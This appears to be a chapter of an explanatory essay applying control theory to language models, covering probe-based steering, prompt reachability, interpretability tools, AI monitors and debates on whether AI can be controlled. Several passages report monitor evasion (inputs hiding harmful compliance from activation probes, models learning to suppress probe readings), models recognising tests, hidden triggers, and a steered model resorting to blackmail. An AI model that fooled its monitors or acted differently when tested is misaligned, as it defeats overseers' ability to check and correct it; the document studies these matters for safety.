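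The developers of most language models can record every activation, so the state is formally observable to them. They can also overwrite every activation, so they can put a layer into any state they like. This access is not very helpful, because they don't know which of the 4 million numbers together represent "the recipient is the neighbour without the dog", or what to write in their place. A company that rents the model over the internet is worse off, since it can read and change only text, and many different activations lead to the same text.

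Researchers therefore ask narrower questions. One is whether a sensor can recover a single chosen property, such as the model's internal representation of its input as a likely test. Another is whether a controller can bring a single property of the output, such as its formality, into a chosen range.

### Four nested loops

Amo Alonso and Pavone organise such questions by dividing a generative model into dynamical systems along four axes, each nested inside the next. The robot's language model goes through all four when a customer asks it to leave the groceries next door.

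| Axis | State | What one step does | Where a controller can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Information carried from earlier tokens | Adds information from one more token | The design of the layer |
| Layers | Activations of all tokens | Passes them through one layer | A correction added to the activations |
| Generation steps | The text written so far | Adds one token | The rule that picks the next token |
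| Interactions | The whole context, including replies from the world | Produces a complete reply or action and receives a response | A message added to the context |

A language model runs through all its layers to produce each token, and it produces every token of its reply to complete one interaction. If the model has 60 layers and its reply is 200 tokens long, a single interaction takes 12,000 layer steps.

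With a correction u at the layer and generation axes and a message m from the controller at the interaction axis, the three outer loops are:

- **Layers:** h(next) = layer(h + u)
- **Generation steps:** s(next) = pick(s, F(s), u)
- **Interactions:** c(next) = world(c, a, m)

F is the whole stack of layers, s is the text so far, c is the context and a is the model's action. The developers know the equations of the first two loops but can seldom predict how they will behave. The third loop passes through the world, for which nobody can write the equations. A controller in that loop can observe only finished actions and respond only with more text, so Amo Alonso and Pavone want it to be the last line of defence, with other controllers acting earlier.

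A network's design affects how long an instruction can control its output. In some state-space models, a token's influence on later output has an upper limit that shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step. If that factor is 0.99, the limit falls to 0.7% of its starting value after 500 tokens, which could be a problem if the token belonged to a safety instruction. Attention, the mechanism in most large language models, compares each token directly with all earlier ones and so has no such limit, though it can still give an old instruction little weight.

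Some standard parts of a network are also familiar control devices. Normalisation is a form of feedback, because it measures the size of the activations and scales them back to a fixed size. A skip connection is a feedforward path, because it carries the activations past a layer unchanged and adds the layer's contribution to them. Without skip connections, the activations of different tokens become more alike with depth, until the tokens are hard to distinguish in the later layers. When researchers varied the strength of the skip connections in two trained networks, the activations became this similar only when the strength was close to zero.

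On the generation axis, the comparison shows a weakness in how developers train models. During pretraining, a model predicts each token from correct text, but in use it continues its own text, including any errors. Amo Alonso and Pavone liken this to fitting a model of a plant to recordings made without feedback. Such a model can have small prediction errors and still be useless for designing a feedback loop, as with the two components that gave nearly identical outputs until somebody closed the loop around them. Control engineers have a theory for fitting models to closed-loop data, but nobody has yet extended it to text generation on this scale.

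The framework adds no new technique, as Amo Alonso and Pavone acknowledge, and its value depends on whether engineers can combine the controllers it describes. So far researchers have designed and tested them one axis at a time. Suppose a controller between the layers keeps the robot's messages cheerful, and a customer reports a death in the family and asks for a plain reply. The controller would counteract the customer's request as a disturbance. Engineers have methods for coordinating fast and slow control loops in chemical plants and aircraft, but have not yet applied them to these controllers.

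### A controller between the layers

The clearest example in the framework combines a linear probe with a steering vector. Engineers first choose a property, such as the negativity of a text, fit a probe for it at each layer, and choose a permitted range from r_min to r_max. While the model runs, the controller does the following at each layer:

1. It computes the reading r = w·h + b.
2. If r lies in the range, it changes nothing.
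3. If r is above r_max, it adds (r_max − r)·w/‖w‖² to h, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squares of the entries of w.
4. If r is below r_min, it does the same with r_min.
5. It passes the result to the next layer.

For example, if there are only two activations, h = (2, 1), with w = (3, 4), b = 0 and r_max = 5, the reading is 10, which is 5 too high. Since ‖w‖² is 25, the controller adds −5·(3, 4)/25, or (−0.6, −0.8). The new activations are (1.4, 0.2), and their reading is 5. The correction has length 1. No shorter correction could lower the reading to 5, because a correction along w changes the reading more than any other of the same length.

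Each correction is guaranteed to leave the reading in the permitted range and to move the activations no further than that requires. An ordinary steering vector of fixed strength, by contrast, pushes just as hard when the text is already mild. The controller computes the reading from the same activations it changes, so the reading can't overshoot the way the robot did when its tyres responded 2.2 times as strongly as expected.

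None of this guarantees that the text will be less negative, because the range limits only the probe's reading. If the probe is wrong, the controller holds the wrong quantity steady, just as a robot with a faulty camera would keep the wrong distance from a lamp post. The effect of a change in h on the final text is also unknown, so the steering rule still has an uncertain factor b, which now comes from the remaining layers instead of the wheels.

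The evidence that the method works is therefore experimental. The controller made text from the language model Llama-3-8B less negative while keeping it about as natural as before. In a simulator, a robot whose network had this controller moved more slowly but completed its tasks about as often. Capping the motor command would be a simpler way to limit speed and would give a firmer guarantee. The method is more useful for reducing negativity, which has no equivalent cap.

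### How far prompts can drive a model

People who can't access a model's activations have to steer it with text. In 2023 Aman Bhargava and colleagues treated the prompt as a control input and tested which next tokens a short prompt can produce. They took passages from Wikipedia, placed a prompt of up to ten tokens in front, and ran an automated search for a prompt that would make a chosen token the model's top prediction. They succeeded in more than 97% of cases when the chosen token was the one that actually came next in the passage, and at least 85% of the time for the 75 tokens the model rated most likely. Some prompts made a token the model had rated among the least likely its top prediction.

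The models are old now and had only 7 to 40 billion parameters, and a single token is much less than a behaviour. This kind of search can prove that something is reachable but not that it is unreachable, because a better search might succeed where this one failed.

A later method estimates the range of outputs a controller can reach over a whole conversation. Engineers divide a property of the output into Q cells, for example ten degrees of formality, run many conversations with randomly chosen interventions, and record which cells the replies land in. According to Amo Alonso and Pavone, they need at least

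J = ln(δ/Q)/ln(1 − ε)

conversations, or Q if that is larger. Here ε is the precision and 1 − δ the confidence. For ten cells, with ε and δ both at 5%, J is 104. A system also has to work however the conversation begins. To find what is reachable from at least 90% of openings, with 95% confidence and a permitted overcount of 5%, engineers need 57 openings, so about 5,900 conversations in all.

In a test with Gemma3-4B, a small model from Google, the controller could only comment on each reply's formality, without giving examples. After five turns, the levels of formality it could reach from at least 90% of openings covered barely half the range.

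Amo Alonso and Pavone describe the remaining cells as certified unreachable, which is too strong. If none of 104 random conversations lands in a cell, engineers can conclude that such conversations land there less than 5% of the time. A prompt that random sampling would find once in a million tries might still reach that cell, and Bhargava and colleagues searched for such prompts. The sampled range is a good guide to what an ordinary user can achieve, but a developer worried about attackers needs the range found by searching.

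### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Developers would have a strong reason to steer a model's activations if it worked better than asking for what they want in a prompt. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues tested this in 2025 with AxBench, a benchmark with 500 concepts, on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. They tried to make each model bring a concept into its answers to ordinary requests. Another language model gave every answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the request and how fluent it was. The score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings. An answer rated 2, 2 and 0.5 scores only 1, so a method can't do well by repeating the concept in broken sentences.

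They also tested how well each method detects a concept. The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher reading than a text without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The table gives rounded averages.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Fine-tuning, best of three kinds | 0.7 | Not tested |
| Steering vector trained for both tasks | 0.5 | 0.9 |
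| Difference between two averages | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Feature from a sparse autoencoder | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Weights of a linear probe | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few vectors from a long learned list. These vectors are called features. Interpretability researchers had high hopes for them, but in AxBench they steered no better than a vector computed by subtraction. A linear probe was among the best detectors but the worst at steering. The controller between the layers also pushes activations along a linear probe's weights. It may work better because it corrects every layer, whereas the AxBench methods intervened at only one.

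Later work has narrowed the gap between steering and prompting. Some of the same researchers trained steering vectors on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and came much closer to matching prompting on models of up to 27 billion parameters. Another team trained a network to write a new steering vector for each request, and reported that it worked as well as prompting. Dana Arad and colleagues found that steering with sparse autoencoders works two to three times as well if researchers first discard features that respond to a concept in the input but have little effect on the output.

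Steering has a security advantage over prompting even when the two work equally well. When used to suppress a concept, the vectors trained on pairs of answers withstood adversarial messages that defeated a prompt. A developer can also apply a vector at every step, whereas a written reminder may lose its effect, as it did within three turns in Anthropic's replays of Claude Mythos 5.

Steering has its own side effects. A stronger push makes the output express more of the concept, but beyond some point the output also becomes less coherent. Steering may also affect related properties. Anthropic found in 2024 that a feature apparently concerned with gender bias also changed a model's scores for age bias. Daniel Tan and colleagues found in the same year that one vector can have very different effects on different inputs, and that for some behaviours it pushed the model the wrong way on a large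 share of inputs. This is a more serious problem for a controller because, as with the robot's steering rule, changing the strength of the push doesn't correct its direction.

### Telling a correlation from a cause

A probe can read a property perfectly from activations that don't affect the output. Suppose a network has two activations that are always equal in ordinary text, and the later layers use only the first. A probe that reads the second is always right, but changing that activation has no effect on the output. A controller that adjusted it to keep the probe's reading in range would report that everything was in range while the network's behaviour stayed the same. To find out which activation matters, researchers have to change each one separately and see whether the output changes.

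Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) describes two features that activate when Claude models are asked "What is the color of grass?" Both seem to represent green, and they respond to similar texts and favour similar words. Suppressing one changes the answer from green to red, while suppressing the other has no effect.

The researchers then looked at which later features each one connects to. The feature that had no effect connects mainly to features for the numerical codes that programmers use for colours, so they asked for the code for green. Suppressing the feature now changed the answer to the code for blue. A finding that a feature doesn't cause an answer may therefore hold only for the question tested. A monitoring team that had dropped the feature after the first question would have missed its effect on the second.

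They repeated this with ten groups of three to five similar features, only one of which could change the answer to a given question. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, ranked the features in each group using their usual descriptions. It scored 0.446, hardly better than chance, on a scale where 0 is perfect and random ordering averages 0.5. When it also saw the later features, its score improved to 0.355. Ten groups is a small sample, but people who choose features to monitor by reading their descriptions should expect to pick the wrong ones often.

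Researchers can also use interventions to trace a failure to its source. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes 129 two-choice questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the user meant to do harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced the drop to features for harm and refusal, which together reduced the model's attention to the correct answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

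That is good evidence that the feature helps to cause these wrong answers. It is weaker evidence that people were right to name the feature "refusal", and it doesn't explain the 7% of questions that the model still got wrong. Strengthening a feature requires even more care. When researchers strengthened several features that all seemed to concern desperation, only one made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail. This shows that artificially strengthening that feature can produce blackmail, but a model that blackmails somebody without this intervention may do so through a different mechanism.

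### How an approximate account can mislead

Researchers explain a whole behaviour by drawing a circuit, a diagram of which features affect which others. The diagram usually describes a simplified replacement for the network, such as the sum of features from a sparse autoencoder, so it leaves out whatever the replacement fails to reproduce.

A sparse autoencoder's approximation of a layer can leave out a lot. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that when the best sparse autoencoders of the time were inserted into one layer of a language model, it predicted text only about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computation. Papers tended to obscure this by reporting the loss on a linear scale, which makes the last improvements look minor even though they require most of the computation. A circuit that runs through many layers needs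 a replacement in each, and the errors may add up. Newer methods may lose less, but the question of how much they leave out still applies.

Suppose the features account for 95% of the variation in the robot's language model, and engineers find none related to entering private gardens. The cause of such behaviour could still be in the other 5%, particularly if the behaviour is rare. Like the table of errors for the aeroplane's camera network, a description that is accurate on average can't prove that something never happens.

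A circuit can also be incomplete. If a network has two mechanisms that do the same job, disabling one may change nothing, and researchers may wrongly conclude that it plays no part. If both mechanisms cause a harmful behaviour and researchers find and remove only one, the behaviour may seem to be gone until an input activates the other.

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire thinks the field turned to such replacements for a bad reason. Early researchers found single neurons that responded to unrelated things, such as the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and concluded that networks pack many concepts into few neurons. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that ordinary flaws in the network's design and in the researchers' tools caused most of this confusion. Almost no neurons in the last layer of one well-known image network were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% are in a version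 with later design improvements and the same size and training data. Cammarata treats the argument as a working hypothesis and extends it to most neurons in language models with up to trillions of parameters. If it holds, researchers could study the network itself and avoid the errors of a replacement, though they would still have to work out what billions of interpretable parts do together.

### Interpretability teams change direction

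In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks and would instead work directly on safety problems, measuring its progress by experiment. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the decision, describes an influential example, Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised when it was being tested, in which simple steering worked better than complex methods.

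Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team's main aim had been to fully understand a network's mechanisms by splitting the network into interpretable components and describing how they interact. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now focuses on work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

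One reason to look inside a model is that the usual monitors may be getting worse. They read a model's output and written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is to investigate incidents such as the 2026 attacks on real computers, where much depends on what a model thought its surroundings were.

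Tools that turn internal activity into text have made more progress than attempts to explain circuits completely. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One writes a description of an activation, and the other is trained to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Both receive a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original.

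In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used these descriptions to find cases where the model thought it was being tested but did not say so, and they confirmed their findings with other methods. On a benchmark where agents had to identify what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than those without it.

The reward depends on the rebuilt activation and doesn't directly require the description to be true or even readable. It doesn't penalize false details unless they hinder the rebuilding, and the two copies could in principle come to use ordinary words as a private code. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training in all three models they tested.

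A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, uses one linear calculation per layer to list the concepts a model represents there. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (October 2026) presents a version that discards groups of activations with noisy readings, and finds that this version more reliably identifies the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

According to Lindsey, Anthropic now bases some of its monitors for deployed models on text-producing tools of this kind, but the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. They would have to work against people who try to evade them as well as on ordinary traffic. In 2024 Luke Bailey and colleagues searched for inputs that would make a model comply with harmful requests while its activations looked harmless to a monitor. The monitor's detection rate often fell from 100% to zero, and the model still complied about 90% of the time. If developers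 penalise a model during training whenever a probe raises an alarm, the model may also learn to keep the probe's reading low while continuing the behaviour, just as a policy learns to exploit a reward model's errors.

Even an accurate monitor of a network's activations detects only what the network represents. If Claude Mythos 5 represented the computers it attacked as simulated, such a monitor could have missed the attack, as the monitor of its written reasoning did.

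## Whether a system can be controlled without being understood

Interpretability researchers can't yet fully explain how a large neural network works, and they may never be able to. Whether that rules out control depends on what we need to know about a system to control it. Engineers and theorists have argued about this since the 1950s, and both sides cite theorems that often prove less than the titles of the papers suggest.

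### Ashby's black box

*An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), by the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, describes an engineer who has to work out what is inside a sealed "black box" by moving levers and reading dials, without opening it. This problem arose in practice when a secret, sealed bomb-sight became defective and somebody had to decide, without opening it, whether it was worth repairing. Ashby thought everyday life was full of black boxes. For example, a child learns to open a door by working the handle, without seeing the mechanism that links it to the latch.

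If two boxes give the same outputs for every possible sequence of inputs, it makes no difference which one a person controls. Complete knowledge of a box's behaviour would therefore be enough to control it without knowing how it works inside, but nobody can collect that knowledge. A box with ten on-off switches has 1,024 settings and more than a billion sequences of three settings, so an engineer has to assume something about the sequences that nobody has tried.

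Ashby dealt with this by looking for a short list of variables that is enough for prediction. A pendulum has countless properties, including mass, temperature and electrical conductivity, but its angle and angular velocity together determine where it will be a moment later. The angle alone isn't enough, because a pendulum swinging through 10 degrees moves on differently from one released from rest there. The experimenter keeps changing the list until prediction works, and can ignore everything else. For a very large system, such as an economy, Ashby thought a short statement might be enough, such as that it will return to its usual state after a disturbance.

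The best-known result in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* is the law of requisite variety. Under this law, only variety in a regulator's responses can reduce the variety that disturbances cause. Suppose the delivery robot can meet D kinds of disturbance and has R responses, and that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Then:

number of different outcomes ≥ D/R

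With 12 disturbances and 3 responses, there are at least 4 different outcomes, however well the robot chooses.

The condition often fails, which helps the controller. If braking leaves the robot standing still and nobody hurt in all 12 disturbances, one response is enough. A simple guard can therefore contain a planner that has far more actions available. But braking can't get the robot to a customer's door, so the law still limits how much useful work the robot can do with few responses.

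### The good regulator theorem

Engineers had treated building a model as one option among several. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that it was necessary.

In their proof, S stands for events in the system, R for the regulator's responses and Z for the outcomes, which S and R determine together. They measure success by how little the outcomes vary, using the entropy

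H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

which is zero when the outcome is always the same. A regulator is optimal if no other achieves a lower entropy. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator chooses its response as a function of S, so that the same event always produces the same response.

For example, the robot might need high power uphill, medium power on the level and low power downhill to keep a speed of 1 metre per second. Suppose its controller sometimes used high power on the level, so that the speed there was sometimes 1.5 metres per second. This controller would not be optimal, because it could lower the entropy of the speed by always using the setting that gives the more common speed. If two settings gave exactly the same speed, the controller could alternate between them without raising the entropy, but this would make it needlessly complex. The simplest optimal controller therefore has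 one setting for each slope.

In the theorem, "model" refers only to that table of slopes and settings. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models even in this sense, and described them as unnecessarily complex.

John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) points out that the good regulator theorem's proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so a regulator that merely copies its input counts as a model. A regulator that always gives the same response also counts, if that response is optimal. Low entropy doesn't guarantee success either, since a robot that hits the same lamp post at the same speed on every trip produces an outcome with zero entropy. Another blog post, *thoughts on the good regulator theorem*, calls the main result "correct but trivial".

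Wentworth also worked out when a regulator must store a model. In his version, information arrives in two rounds, and the regulator can carry only a summary of the first round into the second. The summary must be as small as possible without making any decision worse. The second round determines which of many tasks the regulator faces. The tasks vary enough that any difference in what the first round implied about the system would change the best action in at least one task. Under these conditions, the summary must contain exactly the probabilities of the system's possible states, given the first round.

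A thermostat doesn't meet these conditions, because it has only one task. A robot that checks the weather at dawn and receives unpredictable orders all day comes closer, and so does a general-purpose agent. But training doesn't make a network optimal or minimize its memory, so the result suggests, but doesn't prove, that such agents will contain models of the world.

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues call an agent a good regulator if some set of joint states of the agent and its environment lies within the desired range and the pair never leaves that set after entering it. They prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment that it updates consistently as sensor readings arrive. The theorem covers systems without randomness. The beliefs may be trivial, which explains how simple artificial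 creatures can perform tasks with no apparent model inside them.

These theorems concern what the controller contains, not what people understand, and the controller may itself be a network that nobody can interpret. Anyone who concludes from them that people must understand an AI system before they can control it must also assume that people are the controller and have to work out every correction themselves.

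### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a related theorem with firmer assumptions. Francis and Wonham (1975) proved it in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*. The theorem shows that a controller that remains stable and keeps regulating correctly when the system's parameters change slightly needs feedback from the quantity it regulates. It also needs a model of the external signals, which are the targets it must follow and the disturbances it must cancel.

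Suppose a crosswind pushes the delivery robot 1 centimetre to the right at every step. The steering rule corrects by b·k times the deviation, so the robot settles where the correction equals the push, at a deviation of 1/(b·k). With b = 1 and k = 0.5, it travels 2 centimetres from the middle. The designer can do better by having the controller keep a running total z of all past deviations:

u = 0.5x + 0.1z

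The total stops changing only when the deviation is zero, so it settles at the value that cancels the wind, and the robot returns exactly to the middle. The designer doesn't need to know how strong the wind is, and the rule works for any b above 0 and below about 4.4.

The running total is the internal model. When there is no deviation to add, it stays constant, like the wind. If the wind swung back and forth every ten seconds, the controller would need a part that oscillates with the same period. In both cases the controller models the wind, not the wheels, whose response is known only roughly. This is encouraging for opaque components, because the theorem requires only that the loop stays stable and the disturbance has a known pattern, not that anyone can explain how the component works.

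Conant and Ashby called regulation by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior", because the error has to occur before the regulator can respond. In their example, a cow's brain can't react to cold air until the cow's blood has cooled, unless its skin detects the cold first. Yet the steering rule responds only to the error and still removes it entirely. The two results are compatible because past errors can be used to predict the effect of a steady wind, but not of a gust that follows no pattern.

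*The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) extends the principle beyond linear systems to plain sets and functions. It still concerns perfect regulation, in which the error falls to exactly zero. Keeping the error within limits is easier. If the robot may stray up to 12 centimetres, the original rule already keeps it within that distance in the crosswind, without a running total. Wonham also says that the principle covers only a primitive kind of intelligence, and leaves learning and adaptation as open problems.

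### Yampolskiy's case against full control

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI. He considers the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He accepts that developers can make AI safer, but much of his argument depends on his standard that anything short of 100% safety is not enough when human survival is at stake.

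Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control by how a self-driving car might respond to "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, it stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it drives to a rest stop, because the passenger probably needs a toilet. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to a gym for their health. Yampolskiy concludes that explicit control is unsafe, that delegated control isn't really control, and that the other two trade off control against safety.

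The trade-off exists, but it concerns how a system should interpret orders. A limit such as "never stop in a traffic lane" is compatible with at least three of the four, and it would make even the literal car safer. The limit also overrides the passenger, but that is a loss of control only if control means the passenger gets whatever they ask for.

Another argument against control is that an AI system ordered to disobey can't obey the order without disobeying it. This paradox proves that no system can carry out every possible order, but the same is true of a lift with a "disobey" button, and it doesn't stop an engineer from keeping the lift between the ground floor and the tenth.

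Yampolskiy also draws on Ashby to argue that people would have to model a superintelligence to regulate it, and that they can't model one. The good regulator theorem doesn't support the first claim, because it shows only that the simplest best response is a function of the system's state. Yampolskiy also quotes Ashby's argument that a regulator driven by errors can never be perfect, since perfect success would leave it no errors to learn from. Black's telephone amplifiers were imperfect in this way, but they worked well enough to carry calls across a continent.

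The law of requisite variety gives Yampolskiy a better argument. A guard that can do nothing but block actions is enough only if every harmful action passes through it. A more capable agent will find more routes around the guard, so the designers' checks must cover more routes, including some the designers haven't thought of. This makes control harder, but not necessarily impossible.

No bridge or aeroplane is 100% safe. If full control means zero risk, it is impossible almost by definition. A proof that the risk can't be zero doesn't show whether it can be one in ten or one in a billion.

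### Proofs about all programs

Yampolskiy's most mathematical argument uses Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem shows that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Some programs behave safely and others do not, so the theorem applies to safety, and no general safety tester can exist.

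Rice's theorem applies to testers that must return a correct "yes" or "no" for every program. It doesn't apply to testers that may also return "don't know". For instance, a developer could accept only programs that come with a proof of safety, and use a simple checker to verify each proof line by line. The checker would reject many safe programs whose proofs nobody had found, but it would never accept an unsafe one, provided the definition of safety was right. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent engineers from designing a program that the checker would accept.

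For a single pass through a neural network, the property is decidable, because the network performs a fixed number of operations and a developer could in principle test every input. But with 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10^5,000 different inputs of 1,000 tokens, which is far too many to test.

Yampolskiy accepts that people can, in theory, design a particular AI system to be safe. A program that plays noughts and crosses, for example, can be verified completely. But Yampolskiy objects that, in practice, safety-minded researchers are unlikely to build the first general AI. In about 2020, a leading machine-learning conference drew more than 10,000 people and its safety workshop perhaps 100, so Yampolskiy puts the chance at about 1%. Even if safety-minded researchers are ten times as productive as the rest, the chance rises only to about 9%.

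Attendance at a workshop is a poor guide to who will build the most advanced systems, or to how much those builders care about safety. The estimate also counts the wrong group, because a developer can care a great deal about safety and still train a large network that nobody knows how to verify, as today's leading laboratories do. Yampolskiy may therefore be right that the systems people actually build won't be checkable, but this is a prediction about developers' choices rather than a theorem.

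### General capability from bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, accepts that learned components may stay opaque. He proposes getting general capability from many specialised services, each with a limited task, instead of one agent that does everything. Developers would control the services by choosing what information each receives and monitoring what passes between them.

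Some of this control doesn't depend on how a component works inside. If the delivery robot's route network never receives customers' names, in training or in use, it can't pass them on to other components. Drexler acknowledges that inference makes this limit less clear. A network that receives only addresses and delivery times might still infer which houses are empty during the day.

A monitor can also look for unusual patterns in the requests between services. In Drexler's example, a system that organises food production would normally use services for preparing and delivering food. If it requested a service for synthesising neurotoxins, a monitor could raise an alarm without knowing how any of the services worked.

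Since 2019, however, developers have mostly built general-purpose systems around a single large language model. The model is trained on text about almost everything, so few kinds of information are reliably absent from it. Such models also exchange messages in ordinary language or code, where a harmful request can look harmless. Someone could still build the system Drexler describes, but its methods of control are much less useful when one component can do most of the tasks itself.

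Drexler also expects strong optimisation to make a component safer, because resources spent on anything but its task would be wasted. This is plausible if the score measures the task correctly. If the score has errors, stronger optimisation exploits them, as it did with reward models, and a component may need fewer resources to score well by cheating than by doing the task.

A system made of narrow services may misbehave even if every service does its job. Drexler concedes that some configurations could behave harmfully in unexpected ways, and expects developers to learn which designs to avoid. Engineers improve most technologies this way, but it requires early failures to be small enough to learn from.

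### Proof against a model of the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that developers should give quantitative guarantees of safety, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants must. Their scheme has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that either proves the system meets the specification in the world model or bounds the probability that it does.

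They argue that tests alone can't provide this. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. Someone could also give a network a trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect. A million safe miles in a self-driving car are evidence for an upper limit on its accident rate only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars.

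Under this scheme, a network could remain opaque if the verifier checked each plan the network proposed. People would need to understand the world model instead, and it must cover every future effect relevant to the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues prefer models that include too much over models that leave something out, and they allow several world models at once when nobody knows which is right.

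Any guarantee of this kind inherits the doubts about its model:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm if the world model is right) + P(the world model is wrong)

Suppose a proof limits the chance of failure to one in a million if its model of the system is right, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important. The overall limit is then just over 1%, and a better proof based on the same model can't bring it below 1%.

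A proof is about symbols, and its conclusion holds in the physical world only as far as the symbols describe that world correctly. Andrew Dickson's critique, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), centres on this limitation. Dickson argues that for the most serious dangers, such as those that act through human biology, nobody has accurate enough models or measurements, and that better theorem provers won't supply them.

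The critique is weaker where physics limits what can happen. A model of the delivery robot needn't predict what a pedestrian will do if it allows for every movement at up to 13 metres per second, faster than any human sprinter. The resulting proof would be sound, though the robot would have to be very cautious. No similar limit exists for how people might react to a language model's message. A model that allowed for every possible reaction would include disasters after any message, so the verifier could not approve any message.

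Critics also used to object that such proofs required too much work. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years. This objection is much weaker now that AI models can write many machine-checkable proofs about software.

Proofs about software establish narrow properties, such as that a program can't crash with a memory error. The "world" in such a proof is a programming language or a set of chip instructions, both of which people have defined precisely. Nobody has written an equivalent definition of a pedestrian or a patient. Making proofs easier to produce reduces the first term in the formula above but doesn't change the second.

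Such proofs could still help with control, because the software for a guard, or for the isolated environment where developers test an agent, is a good candidate for verification. But Anthropic's test environments had an open internet connection in 2026 because of a misunderstanding between two organisations. Verified software would not have prevented the incidents unless someone had also checked that its stated assumptions matched the actual network.

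### A few measured quantities

Amo Alonso and Pavone's comparison with jet engines and chemical reactors suggests a third way to control a system without fully understanding it, by measuring and correcting a few relevant quantities. Engineers can control a jet engine without tracking each molecule of fuel, just as they can predict a pendulum's swing without knowing its temperature.

However, the engineers knew from physics that temperature and pressure mattered, which way each would move when they opened a valve, and roughly how fast. The steering rule requires similar knowledge, because it can work despite a large error in the size of b, but not if the sign is wrong.

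Researchers can measure and correct some quantities in a language-model agent, such as the negativity of its text, but they don't have a set of quantities that is enough to predict whether the agent will do serious harm. A measured quantity can also stop predicting the harm once someone starts to control it, as happens when training penalises a model for setting off a probe. A reactor's temperature, by contrast, means the same thing whether or not anyone is regulating it.

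The engineering precedent therefore suggests that people can control a component without fully explaining it, as long as they know which few facts about it matter. Engineers seldom learned those facts without looking inside the machine.

### Medicines used before anyone could explain them

Doctors have often used medicines they couldn't explain. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane didn't discover until 1971 that it works by blocking the production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder since the middle of the twentieth century, but researchers still don't fully know how it steadies mood.

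Lithium is also a good example of feedback control. Too little has no effect and too much is poisonous, so doctors measure its concentration in the blood and adjust the dose, usually aiming for about 0.6 to 1.0 millimoles per litre. They can do this without knowing how lithium works because long experience has shown which quantity to measure and what range is safe.

The comparison suits a narrow AI component that its makers have frozen, such as the robot's camera network. They can test it on a representative sample, approve it for stated conditions and watch for problems afterwards. Even then, rare harms can go unnoticed for a long time. People had taken aspirin for about 80 years before studies linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children.

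The comparison with drugs fits a general-purpose agent much less well. Developers may replace a model within weeks, whereas an aspirin tablet contains the same molecule every year. A trial tests a drug for a particular illness at a particular dose, but nobody can list all the tasks that people will give an agent. Some models can also recognise signs of a test and may behave differently as a result, which a drug can't do. Many copies of an agent can make the same mistake at the same moment and affect people who never chose to use it, whereas a drug usually harms only the people who take it. Developers also have no measurement that warns of harm from an agent as reliably as a blood test warns of lithium poisoning.
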